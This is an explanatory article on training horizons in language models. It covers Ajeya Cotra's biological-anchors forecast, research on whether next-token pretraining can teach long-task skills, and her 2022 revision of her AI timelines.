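# Can short-horizon language model pretraining produce competence at long tasks?

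## What is a training horizon, and why would long tasks need long training?

A training horizon is, loosely, how much a model does between taking an action and finding out whether it helped. Language models spend most of their training guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in passages that people wrote. Each guess is corrected immediately, so the horizon is about as short as it can be. Many of the tasks that people want these models to do are far longer. Repairing a large program can take hours, and writing a scientific paper can take months. Researchers disagree about whether training with such a short horizon can also teach planning, many-step reasoning and coherence over long work, or whether a model has to practise long tasks from beginning to end.

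In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast of when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimate of the computing needed to train such a system varied by a factor of about ten million depending on the training horizon she assumed.

### How language models learn

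A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Cotra (2020) calculated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that a person would need about 3,000 years to read that much without a break.

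Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining. Cotra's sketch of an automated customer-service agent shows the usual order of steps. Pretraining on internet text produces a model that writes passable English. The developer then fine-tunes it with more next-token prediction, this time on transcripts of real service calls, so that it learns what a representative would say. The last step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. In the sketch, customers or supervisors rate calls, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the agent to raise the predicted rating.

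In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to score, and can be a single reply or an entire game of StarCraft. Long episodes are expensive. As Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) explains, a million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. Long episodes are also harder to learn from. They leave more room for mistakes, and *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that it becomes harder to work out which earlier decisions led to success or failure. For example, a loss in a ten-minute game gives the model only one result for thousands of actions.

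### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" has come to cover several quantities that need not move together. Consider a detective novel of 100,000 words.

Cotra's effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. She measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of data that corresponds to one second of human experience, or about three or four words of reading. A model trained to predict novels token by token gets feedback on each prediction within a fraction of a subjective second. If the model instead writes a whole novel and is trained only on an editor's grade, the horizon is much longer, since just reading 100,000 words takes about eight subjective hours. Cotra imagined a training run in which the model worked on its novel for a few subjective years before a human overseer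 commented on the result.

A dependency span is how far back in the text a model must look for the information it needs to predict a token. When the detective names the culprit in the last chapter, the decisive clue may be 80,000 words earlier. The model needs that clue to predict the name, but it still gets feedback immediately after its guess, so ordinary pretraining can combine long spans with fast feedback. But tokens that depend on a distant clue are rare, so a change to the model that improved only those tokens would take a lot of text to detect. Cotra's definition of a training horizon allows for such rare but important inputs, so under that definition the horizon of next-token training can exceed one token for some skills.

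A task time horizon measures what a finished model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, uses the term for the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. If an author needs a year to write the novel, it is a year-long task, even for a model that types it out in an hour. The figure measures the human labour that a model can replace. METR (2026) cautions that it does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models that succeed usually finish much faster than people do.

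When people say next-token training has a short horizon, they are describing how soon the model gets feedback. When they say a model has a horizon of several hours, they mean it can do tasks that take a person that long. Whether a short training horizon limits the length of tasks a model can do is an empirical question. *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that it does. It attributes models' trouble with long tasks to training mostly on short ones, and guesses that the training mix is 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. A footnote acknowledges that the group's definition of a horizon differs somewhat from Cotra's. Anyone who thinks that token prediction carries over to long tasks expects that a model can have a long task horizon despite a short training horizon.

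### The biological anchors formula

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a single model which, copied and put to work everywhere, would transform the economy. Nobody had built one, so she used the human brain as a reference point, and called her estimates "biological anchors". Her report weighs six hypotheses. Three of them, which together carry most of the probability, assume a neural network of roughly brain scale and share one formula:

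Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing a training run uses. The symbols stand for the following.

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's central value was 1e16 FLOP (a one followed by sixteen zeros), ten times her central estimate for the brain.
- P is the number of parameters, centred on 3e14, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
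- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes up.

The terms in the formula apply from right to left. The model's size determines how many data points it needs, H converts these into subjective seconds of experience, and F converts those seconds into arithmetic operations. Because H is a multiplier, doubling the horizon doubles the computation required, although *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) reports a toy experiment in which the requirement rose less than proportionally.

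The hard part is deciding what counts as a data point. Training tries small changes to a model, and Cotra formally defines H as the average amount of data the model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether such a change made performance better or worse. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), she gave examples with increasingly long horizons. A language model predicts a word and learns how well it did. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes and then learns whether it won. A student works for an hour on a college mathematics problem before checking the answers at the back of the book. An animal lives for years, and the only result is whether it reproduced.

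Cotra distinguished a long wait for feedback from a noisy signal. A program that labels photographs and receives a verdict on only one label in ten needs more photographs, but it can process them all at the same time, since no label depends on another. The outcome of making a pot of coffee is clear, but nobody can judge it until someone has walked to the kitchen, brewed the coffee and poured it, unless the trainer rewards partial progress. She kept the two apart because she expected horizons to grow. By her account, the Atari-playing systems of 2015 used settings under which only the next seven seconds mattered, and by 2020 the horizon for systems playing StarCraft and the video game Dota was five to ten minutes. In her written definition, however, noise, randomness and the rarity of important cases also lengthen H, so it is not simply the length of an episode.

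She considered values of H from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty about the neural-network hypotheses. (She told Filan that the brain's computing power mattered most across the whole forecast, and H second.) She therefore split the range into bands and estimated how likely each was to describe the way to train a transformative model with the least computation.

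| Band | Range of H, in subjective time | Median H | Median training requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes (1,000 seconds) | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 8.8 hours (as printed) to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |

The printed lower edge of the long band, 8.8 hours, looks like an error. Cotra states that each band spans a factor of a thousand and that the long band has a median of about a year. Both statements hold if the long band begins at 1.7 weeks, where the medium band ends. If it began at 8.8 hours, it would overlap the medium band and have a median of about two months.

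Secondary accounts also differ on the probabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, gives 15% for the short band and 20% for the long one, the reverse of Cotra's own figures. It puts the medians at 1e32 and 1e37 FLOP. The figures in the table come from Part 3 of Cotra's report. Different drafts may explain the mismatch, since Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post releasing the report, that the numbers were still very much in flux. She put the remaining 35% on hypotheses that do not use these bands and on the possibility that every hypothesis was too low.

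GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The short-band median is a hundred million times that. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a rate Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, a training run of that size would have cost a hundred trillion dollars, and one at the long-band median would have cost ten million times more. She expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to close such gaps over time. A longer horizon therefore meant a later forecast, and the choice of band could move the date by decades.

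### Why long horizons seemed necessary

GPT-3 already produced fluent text after training with a very short horizon, and Cotra thought that models trained on short-horizon problems could take over more than 5% of economically valuable work. Her case for long horizons rested on her view that a transformative model must be able to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.

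She derived that requirement by asking what a model would have to do to speed up economic growth tenfold. It might replace workers across a wide range of jobs, and would then have to learn the particulars of each job as a new employee does. Or it might accelerate research, and would then have to master unfamiliar fields with little human help, because human researchers could not keep up. Either way, the training data could not fully cover in advance what the model needed to know.

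SGD, the training algorithm, is nowhere near that efficient. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost any subject than any person has read, but was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Cotra suggested this was because people use heuristics and reasoning to decide what to conclude from each piece of information, while SGD applies the same kind of update to every data point. SGD had not become dramatically more efficient in this respect over decades of use, so she doubted that researchers would design by hand an algorithm that learned as people do.

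That left meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning new skills by itself. SGD would still train the model slowly, but the trained model would have its own, faster way of learning. The question is then how long a test must run to show which of two nearly identical models learns better.

Many animals learn skills that their ancestors never needed. Dogs, for example, learn over months to herd sheep or guide the blind. Cotra inferred from this that natural selection had tuned brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations. An animal that learns slightly faster leaves slightly more offspring, but the result shows only after a generation, which probably lasted several months or years over the relevant period. Cotra took this as a first reason to expect that H for meta-learning, and perhaps for other abilities that evolution favoured, would also be months or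 years.

She took only the length of a single trial from evolution, and estimated the number of trials from the behaviour of existing neural networks. Her report treated the idea that training would need as much computation as natural selection had used as a separate hypothesis, with a median of 1e41 FLOP and a 10% probability.

She also sketched what training with such a horizon might look like. Many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary method would favour the copies that gathered the most reward. The simulation would have to run much faster than real time, or training would take too long, so only a tiny proportion of the interactions could be with humans.

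The evolutionary step is the weakest part of the argument. Generation length is how long each trial took in natural selection, which does not show that a trial has to take that long, and a human trainer can give feedback that was absent in evolution. Cotra accepted this, calling the long band a "naive" default that erred on the cautious side. She gave the medium band the most weight because she expected some mixture of intermediate rewards, breaking tasks into parts, and skills carrying over from short tasks to long ones to reduce H by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The claim about GPT-3 was also open to challenge, because the model could already pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks like meta-learning from next-token prediction alone. Cotra replied that these were mostly tasks a person would understand from the description and carry out in under a minute.

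### The video-game calculation

Cotra wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet convincingly shown a model learning something that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as an unfamiliar video game. She used her formula to show that the amount of compute needed for such training could alone explain the gap, even if meta-learning works.

People take several hours to learn a new game well, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the size of the model she looked to animals, guessing that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, which on her conversion means about 1e12 FLOP per second. She took a tenth of that, so F is 1e11, and at least 3e9 parameters for P. From her estimates of how data needs grow, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. The sum then goes as follows:

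1. P^α is (3e9)^0.8, or about 3.8e7.
2. Multiplying by K gives about 6.5e10 data points, which is 65 billion hour-long attempts at learning a game.
3. Multiplying by H gives about 2.3e14 subjective seconds, or more than seven million years of play.
4. Multiplying by F gives about 2.3e25 FLOP, which Cotra rounds to 2e25.

Her report prints 1e11, the value of F, where P belongs. Using 1e11 for P would give about 4e26 FLOP. The published answer follows only if P is 3e9.

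At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $200 million. AlphaStar, among the most expensive runs then known, had cost about $1 million. Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had spent 200 times as much to teach a model to play video games, which has little commercial value. Almost all of the expense comes from the horizon, H. If H were one second and everything else were unchanged, training would take about 6.5e21 FLOP and cost about $65,000.

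The calculation shows that the failures of meta-learning up to 2020 were compatible with long horizons, but not that long horizons caused them, because it assumes the one-hour figure from the start. Cotra told Filan what kind of result would change her mind. Researchers would train a model on many levels of a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*, in which a good player may need an hour to solve a level and gets no score until then. If the training compute matched a horizon of half an hour or more, she would keep her approach. If training took much less compute, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons. She said that, at the time of the interview, nobody had studied effective horizon length directly.

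## Why might predicting the next token teach skills that take hours?

The argument that short horizons can be enough starts from text, whereas Cotra's argument for long horizons started from evolution, in which a single trial lasts a lifetime. A model that predicts every token of a document well has, in effect, learned to predict the whole document. Many documents took months of work to produce, and some record that work step by step. A model learning to write those steps is corrected immediately, even if the person who first took them waited years to see the benefit. It can then carry out short steps one after another, and methods that work on short problems may also work on long ones. Every part of this argument depends on conditions that can fail, even the claim about predicting whole documents, which looks purely mathematical.

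### Predicting tokens and predicting documents

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + ... + log P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. Their sum, 4.6 nats, is the negative logarithm of 0.01, the probability of the whole text. Lowering the loss on next tokens is therefore the same objective as raising the probability of whole documents. If a perfect predictor wrote by drawing each token from its predicted probabilities, its novels and proofs would be statistically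 identical to human ones, with mistakes in the same proportion.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove this equivalence and point out that it ignores how much computation is needed. Perfect prediction can therefore be infeasible even for text that was easy to write. Their example is a sentence that gives a large number and then lists its prime factors. A person can write it easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that predicts it from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it, and computer scientists generally assume that no efficient method exists for products of two large random primes.

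Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used a similar list of primes and products in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He concluded that predicting internet text can take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. That is true of getting a perfect score, but real models fall short of one, and we can't tell from the chain rule which tokens they will get wrong.

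### How much of the loss depends on the plot

Suppose a model averages 2 nats per token on a 2,000-token story, for a total loss of 4,000 nats. Near the beginning, the narrator mentions that the gardener is left-handed. That fact determines five later tokens, and a model that used it would lower its loss on each by 3 nats. Three nats is a factor of about 20 in probability, enough to raise the right word from 4% to 80%. The total reduction is only 15 nats, under 0.4% of the loss, which would lower the average from 2 to 1.9925 nats per token.

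Real text is similarly lopsided. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on passages from sources such as news articles, government reports and book chapters, and measured how much of the preceding text each prediction needed. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75% to 80% of predictions. These figures cover only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently, which probably excludes many hard ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found a more widespread benefit. Doubling the context length lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all of its settings. The two findings are compatible if distant text helps many tokens slightly and a few tokens a lot.

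A signal this weak can still shape a model, because the useful corrections are consistent across stories while the noise partly cancels. Suppose one small adjustment to the model lowers the loss on each of the five plot tokens by 0.03 nats and randomly raises or lowers the loss on every other token by about 0.01 nats. Over one story, the gain is 0.15 nats, but the random changes add up to about 0.45 nats and hide it. Over 100 similar stories, the gain grows to 15 nats and the random changes to only about 4.5.

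A hundred such stories contain 200,000 tokens, or about 18 hours of reading at the rate behind Cotra's 3,000-year figure for GPT-3. This skill therefore has an effective horizon of many hours by her definition, even though every correction is immediate. Training on these stories is more practical than training on an 18-hour episode, because the computer can process the stories in parallel and the same tokens also teach the model grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge.

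Whether a model learns the signal also depends on its size. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains that the detail a pretrained model picks up depends on its capacity and on the signal-to-noise ratio in training. Measurements support the idea that models learn distant connections late. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. Finished models predicted web text steadily better with more context, out to about 10,000 characters, but the improvement seemed to level off for poetry.

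Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, took government reports of 32,000 tokens and selected the tokens that a reference model predicted well with the full text but much worse with only 4,000 nearby tokens. They then trained models of five sizes on varying amounts of text, first in short sequences and then in long ones. Within the tested range, the loss on the selected tokens fell smoothly with model size and with the amount of each kind of training. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the loss of a model more than three times larger, with an average error below 2%. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it would eventually give a loss below zero.

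The same arithmetic explains why a low average loss is poor evidence of long-range competence. A model could save 15 nats on the story by improving every token by 0.0075 nats, perhaps through better punctuation, and still be unable to identify the murderer. In 2020, Cotra expected language models to make more mistakes in the logical consistency of a long narrative than in grammar, because they get more practice at grammar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which models' average loss on long texts did not track how well they understood them. Loss did track understanding when researchers measured it only on tokens that depend on context. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that averaging the loss discards information that helps predict task performance.

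Average loss can mislead in either direction about a model's abilities. A sceptical post from the GPT-3 era, *larger language models may disappoint you*, describes a worst case in which most of the abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that sampling noise would hide it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a reason for more optimism. It studies coverage, which is roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability for later training to find and strengthen them. The paper proves that next-token training also improves coverage, and that coverage can carry over to new text faster than average loss does.

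### A guarantee for passages of limited length

Cao and Vempala study how good a next-token predictor must be before its longer passages pass for real ones. They make this precise with a "distinguisher", a program that reads a real opening and the next k tokens and returns yes or no. It might check whether each line of a derivation follows from the previous one. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns yes for the model's passages and for real ones.

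Their simplest bound applies to any model. If the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by δ nats per token, no distinguisher has an advantage greater than √(kδ/2) on passages of k tokens. For this bound to guarantee an advantage below 10 percentage points on passages of 2,000 tokens, δ has to be below 0.00001. Missing the gardener's left hand adds 0.0075 nats per token to the loss, 750 times that limit.

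The main theorem avoids the need for such a tiny gap. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a working memory. If some distinguisher can tell a network's passages from real ones, a somewhat larger network could contain that distinguisher and use it to make the suspicious continuations less probable. Cao and Vempala prove that this would lower the next-token loss by at least a²/4k, where a is the distinguisher's advantage. So if a somewhat larger network cannot achieve a noticeably lower loss, no distinguisher up to a given size has much of an advantage. Nobody has to find the distinguisher or know what property it would check. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of such improvements are possible. A developer who picks a size at random from a large enough range has at least a 90% chance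 of needing to compare only two neighbouring sizes.

The network's size grows only polynomially with k and the size of the distinguisher, and does not depend on the document's length. If a small program can check a kind of reasoning, then for passages of up to k tokens, a large enough network with the lowest possible next-token loss would produce valid reasoning of that kind about as often as its training text does.

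The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss any network of that size can reach, which SGD does not guarantee. On the path-star task, a small path-finding puzzle, ordinary next-token training can fail even though a perfect predictor would succeed. Most of today's language models are also transformers, which have a different design from the networks in the theorem. The guarantee covers k tokens that follow a real opening, so it does not cover a model that has been building on its own output for hours. The theorem doesn't estimate how much training text the network would need, and its bound on running time grows exponentially with k. For the many thousands of tokens in an hour-long task, that bound is astronomically large, and the factoring example suggests that some such growth is unavoidable for certain texts. The result therefore answers the objection that a one-token objective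 cannot, in principle, teach long-range structure, but it leaves open what practical training achieves.

### Text as a record of long work

A model can learn how to do long work from text only if the text records that work. A published proof gives the result and a tidied version of the steps, but software projects keep fuller records. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes training documents built at NVIDIA from 12.1 million accepted code changes, with linked bug reports and reviewers' discussions where these existed. Other documents in the collection begin with the first version of a file, list the real edits in order, and end with the final version. A history of several dozen edits may cover months of work, and the model can read it in one pass.

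Such records already reflect what people learned from slow feedback. A programmer may write a test before changing the code because earlier projects went wrong without one. When a model predicts that line, training corrects the prediction immediately, without repeating the failures that taught her the habit.

Cotra's 2020 report gives a reason to expect shorter horizons, which is that developers could train a model to behave in ways that are hard to tell apart from recorded expert behaviour, or have people who understand what leads to good outcomes reward the right behaviour directly. She compared the second method to bringing up children, who do their homework and brush their teeth for an adult's approval long before they see the benefit. Judging an action may also take far fewer parameters than performing it. If so, a modest amount of human data could train a small model to judge actions,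 and that model could provide most of the feedback for training a large one.

Imitation works only if the record of an expert's work shows what she knew at the time and, ideally, why she acted as she did. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) studied learners that could only observe during training and could act only when tested. They learned strategies for discovering causes and then using them, particularly when the records included explanations. According to the paper, though, learning by acting can be substantially more effective. Imitation also requires the model to stay in situations like those in the records, and its accumulating errors can carry it into situations that no expert wrote about.

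### Chaining short steps

Even a decision with consequences over many years may consist of short reasoning steps. Cotra gives the example of an owner who decides to sell her company. The owner reasons that the offer is good because the company isn't worth more. To be worth more, it would need many more users, and she has no good ideas for finding them. A model could learn steps like these and apply them repeatedly in a long argument or a large search through possibilities. The developer could then train the model to produce the conclusion directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind trained its board-game program AlphaZero in essentially this way.

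*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) examines when such chaining helps. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can combine these two facts, which seldom appear together, by first writing "Paris".

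They proved a simple version of this for a row of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before it, and the training data show only neighbouring pairs. The model minimises its prediction loss plus a term that pulls its predictions towards equal probability for every value. When it directly predicts how one variable affects another far along the row, it has no relevant data, so it gives every value equal probability. If it estimates each variable in between first, its average answer is closer to the truth. They call this difference the "reasoning gap".

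The experiments used networks of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1, linked at random and chosen so that some unlinked pairs were strongly related. Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on samples that mostly showed a few connected variables at a time, and kept 25 of the related pairs from ever appearing together. When asked directly about these pairs, the models tended to answer with how common each value was overall. When the models first wrote out other variables of their choice, their estimates, averaged over ten attempts, came very close to the truth after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that saw all the variables together, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to answer directly with the same accuracy.

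Two control conditions show that the benefit of writing intermediate steps depended on which variables appeared together in each sample. Writing the steps brought no substantial benefit when each sample already contained nearly all the variables. It also didn't help when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, since the model then had no reliable steps to chain.

Short passages can teach a model connections longer than any single passage contains, which is encouraging for long tasks. This works only if the training text covers every link well and the model chooses useful steps. The evidence comes from a tiny artificial world in which the answer is one probability. The theorem covers only a single row of variables and does not explain why real transformers fall back on overall frequencies.

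### From short problems to long ones

Some methods work on problems of any length. Cotra thought that a large enough model, trained on sums with one digit, two digits and so on, would probably learn to solve sums of any length, because the ordinary rules of arithmetic are the most natural way to do well on all of them. She also noted that people plan over periods much longer than a generation, which suggests that some of what evolution selected for within one generation carries over to longer periods.

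Research on text gives this partial support. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* found that more training on sequences of 4,000 tokens later lowered the loss on tokens that depend on more distant text. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) links this carry-over to predictions that depend on only a few distant tokens. In one of its experiments, a model trained on 64-token contexts, with a technique for extending them, made good use of 128 tokens. A long project may not meet this condition, because a decision near the end can depend on many earlier results. Both studies also concern the distance between related pieces of text, and carrying a plan through a month of work is a much larger step than using a longer context.

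Long-horizon behaviour may also take few examples to learn. Cotra imagined a simulated body that has to learn to coordinate many joints and to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning coordination takes many examples with immediate feedback, but learning to keep walking left takes very few long ones. If the model needs a million one-step examples and 100 examples of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is about two steps. She thought OpenAI's Dota program might be a real case, because it beat people with superb close combat despite only mediocre strategy over the whole game.

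Cotra gave two further reasons that do not depend on carry-over. First, much valuable work, such as an investor's assessment of a new company, is done in episodes of hours or days. Second, when results take a long time to appear, the model may need to act only at the start, so the developer can wait for the outcome without paying to run it. Cotra expected the infrastructure for these methods to take years to build, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

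How far the horizon falls depends on the mix of long and short training, on which Cotra reported three opposing views. The first is that short-horizon training, especially generative modelling such as next-token prediction, "will dominate". On this view, prediction builds concepts that transfer to many other skills, which then need only a little fine-tuning. The second is that long-horizon training will dominate, because perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must exercise behaviour such as learning a complex skill over months. If 1% of the data points last a year each, the average length is at least three and a half days, however short the others are.

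The third view is that the amount of data falls steadily as the timescale grows. Cotra modelled this with timescales from one second to about 32 years, assigning a fixed fraction of the data to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began her research more sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate and ended very uncertain. She wrote that different intuitions about this seemed to drive much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

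### What text leaves out

All these arguments depend on human text being a good enough record of how people do long work, but people usually publish what succeeded. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, observe that language models' training data rarely includes productive mistakes. They pretrained a model on searches written out in full, with wrong turns and backtracking, and its accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best path. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect for synthetic school math problems. On one difficult set, pretraining on solutions that contained mistakes and their corrections raised accuracy from 78% to 95%. Letting a model trained on error-free solutions retry any step where an error was detected raised accuracy only to 80%.

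Text often omits the writer's thinking too. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a mostly unwritten thought process. The order of a text can also hide the writer's plan. A novelist may choose the culprit before writing the first chapter, but the model processes the chapters in sequence and has to predict where they lead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) rearranged training sequences to address this mismatch, and the models trained on them did better at planning, algorithmic reasoning and story writing.

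Finally, a record of actions often omits their results. An accepted code change, for example, does not usually show the error messages that prompted earlier revisions. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that the data commonly used to prepare models for software work does not preserve this alternation of action and observation. Singhal and colleagues tested how much this omission matters during midtraining, a late stage of next-token prediction before post-training. They midtrained one model only on code, histories, logs and other natural data, and another on a mix that also included a small share of records of AI agents using tools, running tests and recovering from failures. After identical fine-tuning, a model without midtraining fixed 59.7% of the real software faults in a standard benchmark, the model midtrained only on natural data fixed 60.5%, and the model midtrained on the mix fixed 63.5%.

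Developers are now producing the missing records in bulk. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 134 billion tokens of agent records prepared for pretraining. Most came from small and medium-sized models attempting software tasks. Of about two million attempts, 1.1 million passed verification, and these averaged 91,000 tokens each. A model that trains on these records still predicts one token at a time and gets immediate corrections. But each attempt was verified only after it ended, so part of the long feedback loop now takes place while the data is being made instead of during training.

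## What did Ajeya Cotra change in her 2022 forecast, and why?

In 2022, two years after finishing most of her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She mainly changed her mind about what an AI system would have to do to be transformative, and decided that the first such systems might not need the ability she had expected to require the longest training. Language models had improved a great deal in those two years, but her stated reasons did not include a conclusion that next-token training was enough to give them long-horizon skills. She had seen little evidence that the ability she had worried about now needed less training.

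### The old and new probabilities

In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. Her 2022 figures were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Both sets of figures were personal judgements informed by the model, which on its own gave about 46% by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison of her assumptions with those of forecasting tournament participants. The model estimates only when somebody could afford to train a transformative system, which might be some years before anybody builds one.

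Cotra expressed the size of the change as a ratio of odds. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% (odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18) to 35% (odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54), so the odds about tripled. She judged that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. For 2050 the ratio was only 1.5.

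The forecast also became more concentrated. Her probability of transformative AI had previously risen from 10% to 60% between about 2032 and 2064, and now it did so between about 2026 and 2050. Readers found it odd that the new probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year over the next decade. Cotra replied that companies were increasing their spending on training very quickly from a low base, and that she expected progress to slow if that boom ended without transformative AI. Other readers pointed out that she had put 10% on the years up to 2026 and only 5% on the following four. She agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high and was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028.

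### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a change in what the AI she was forecasting had to be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. She expected such a model to multiply the number of scientists and make technology advance explosively. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could automate the rest of science.

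Cotra gave a simplified example. Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly had AI systems that could do AI development and made the field ten times faster, they would need about one year. The date when AI can do AI research therefore matters much more than the date when it can do everything else.

Considering only the automation of AI development lowers two terms in Cotra's formula for training compute. The model can be smaller, because one field should be easier to automate than all fields. Cotra also thought that AI development was unusually well suited to short-horizon training, which reduces H, the effective horizon length. She thanked the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussions of this point.

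One reader objected that human labour may not be what limits AI research. Experiments need computing power, and the reader argued that some of the period's surprisingly fast benchmark results had come from applying a very large amount of it to fairly simple methods. If computing power is the bottleneck, replacing the researchers would speed up research much less than tenfold. Another reader asked whether Cotra's lower bar contradicted her scepticism about sudden leaps in AI ability. She saw no conflict, because coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and she expected them to take over larger and more complicated parts, perhaps rapidly, but without a single sudden leap.

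### Why efficient learning might not be needed

Her second reason was directly about horizons. In 2020, she had argued for long training horizons because she thought a model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She expected a model to acquire that ability only through meta-learning, in episodes about as long as a person needs to learn a typical skill. This had raised her median for H to several subjective hours.

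In 2022 Cotra still believed all of that, but no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn so efficiently. An AI that writes software can stay close to what it has seen in training, because there is so much data to train it on. She listed public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and specially built datasets, including some generated by slightly smaller coding models. She added that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

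The search for better AI methods is also fairly well defined. A model can try many small changes to a network's design, training objective or optimisation algorithm, and keep whatever works. A large number of attempts can make up for limited insight. Cotra expected AI to become an efficient learner eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated the research needed to achieve that.

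Both halves of this argument have weak points. Code records less of programmers' reasoning than Cotra suggested, and in the NVIDIA midtraining experiment, natural records of programming helped much less than a mix that included agents' attempts. One reader doubted that searching through small changes would find more than the easy improvements. Efficient learning might require an entirely new algorithm, which small changes to existing ones may not produce.

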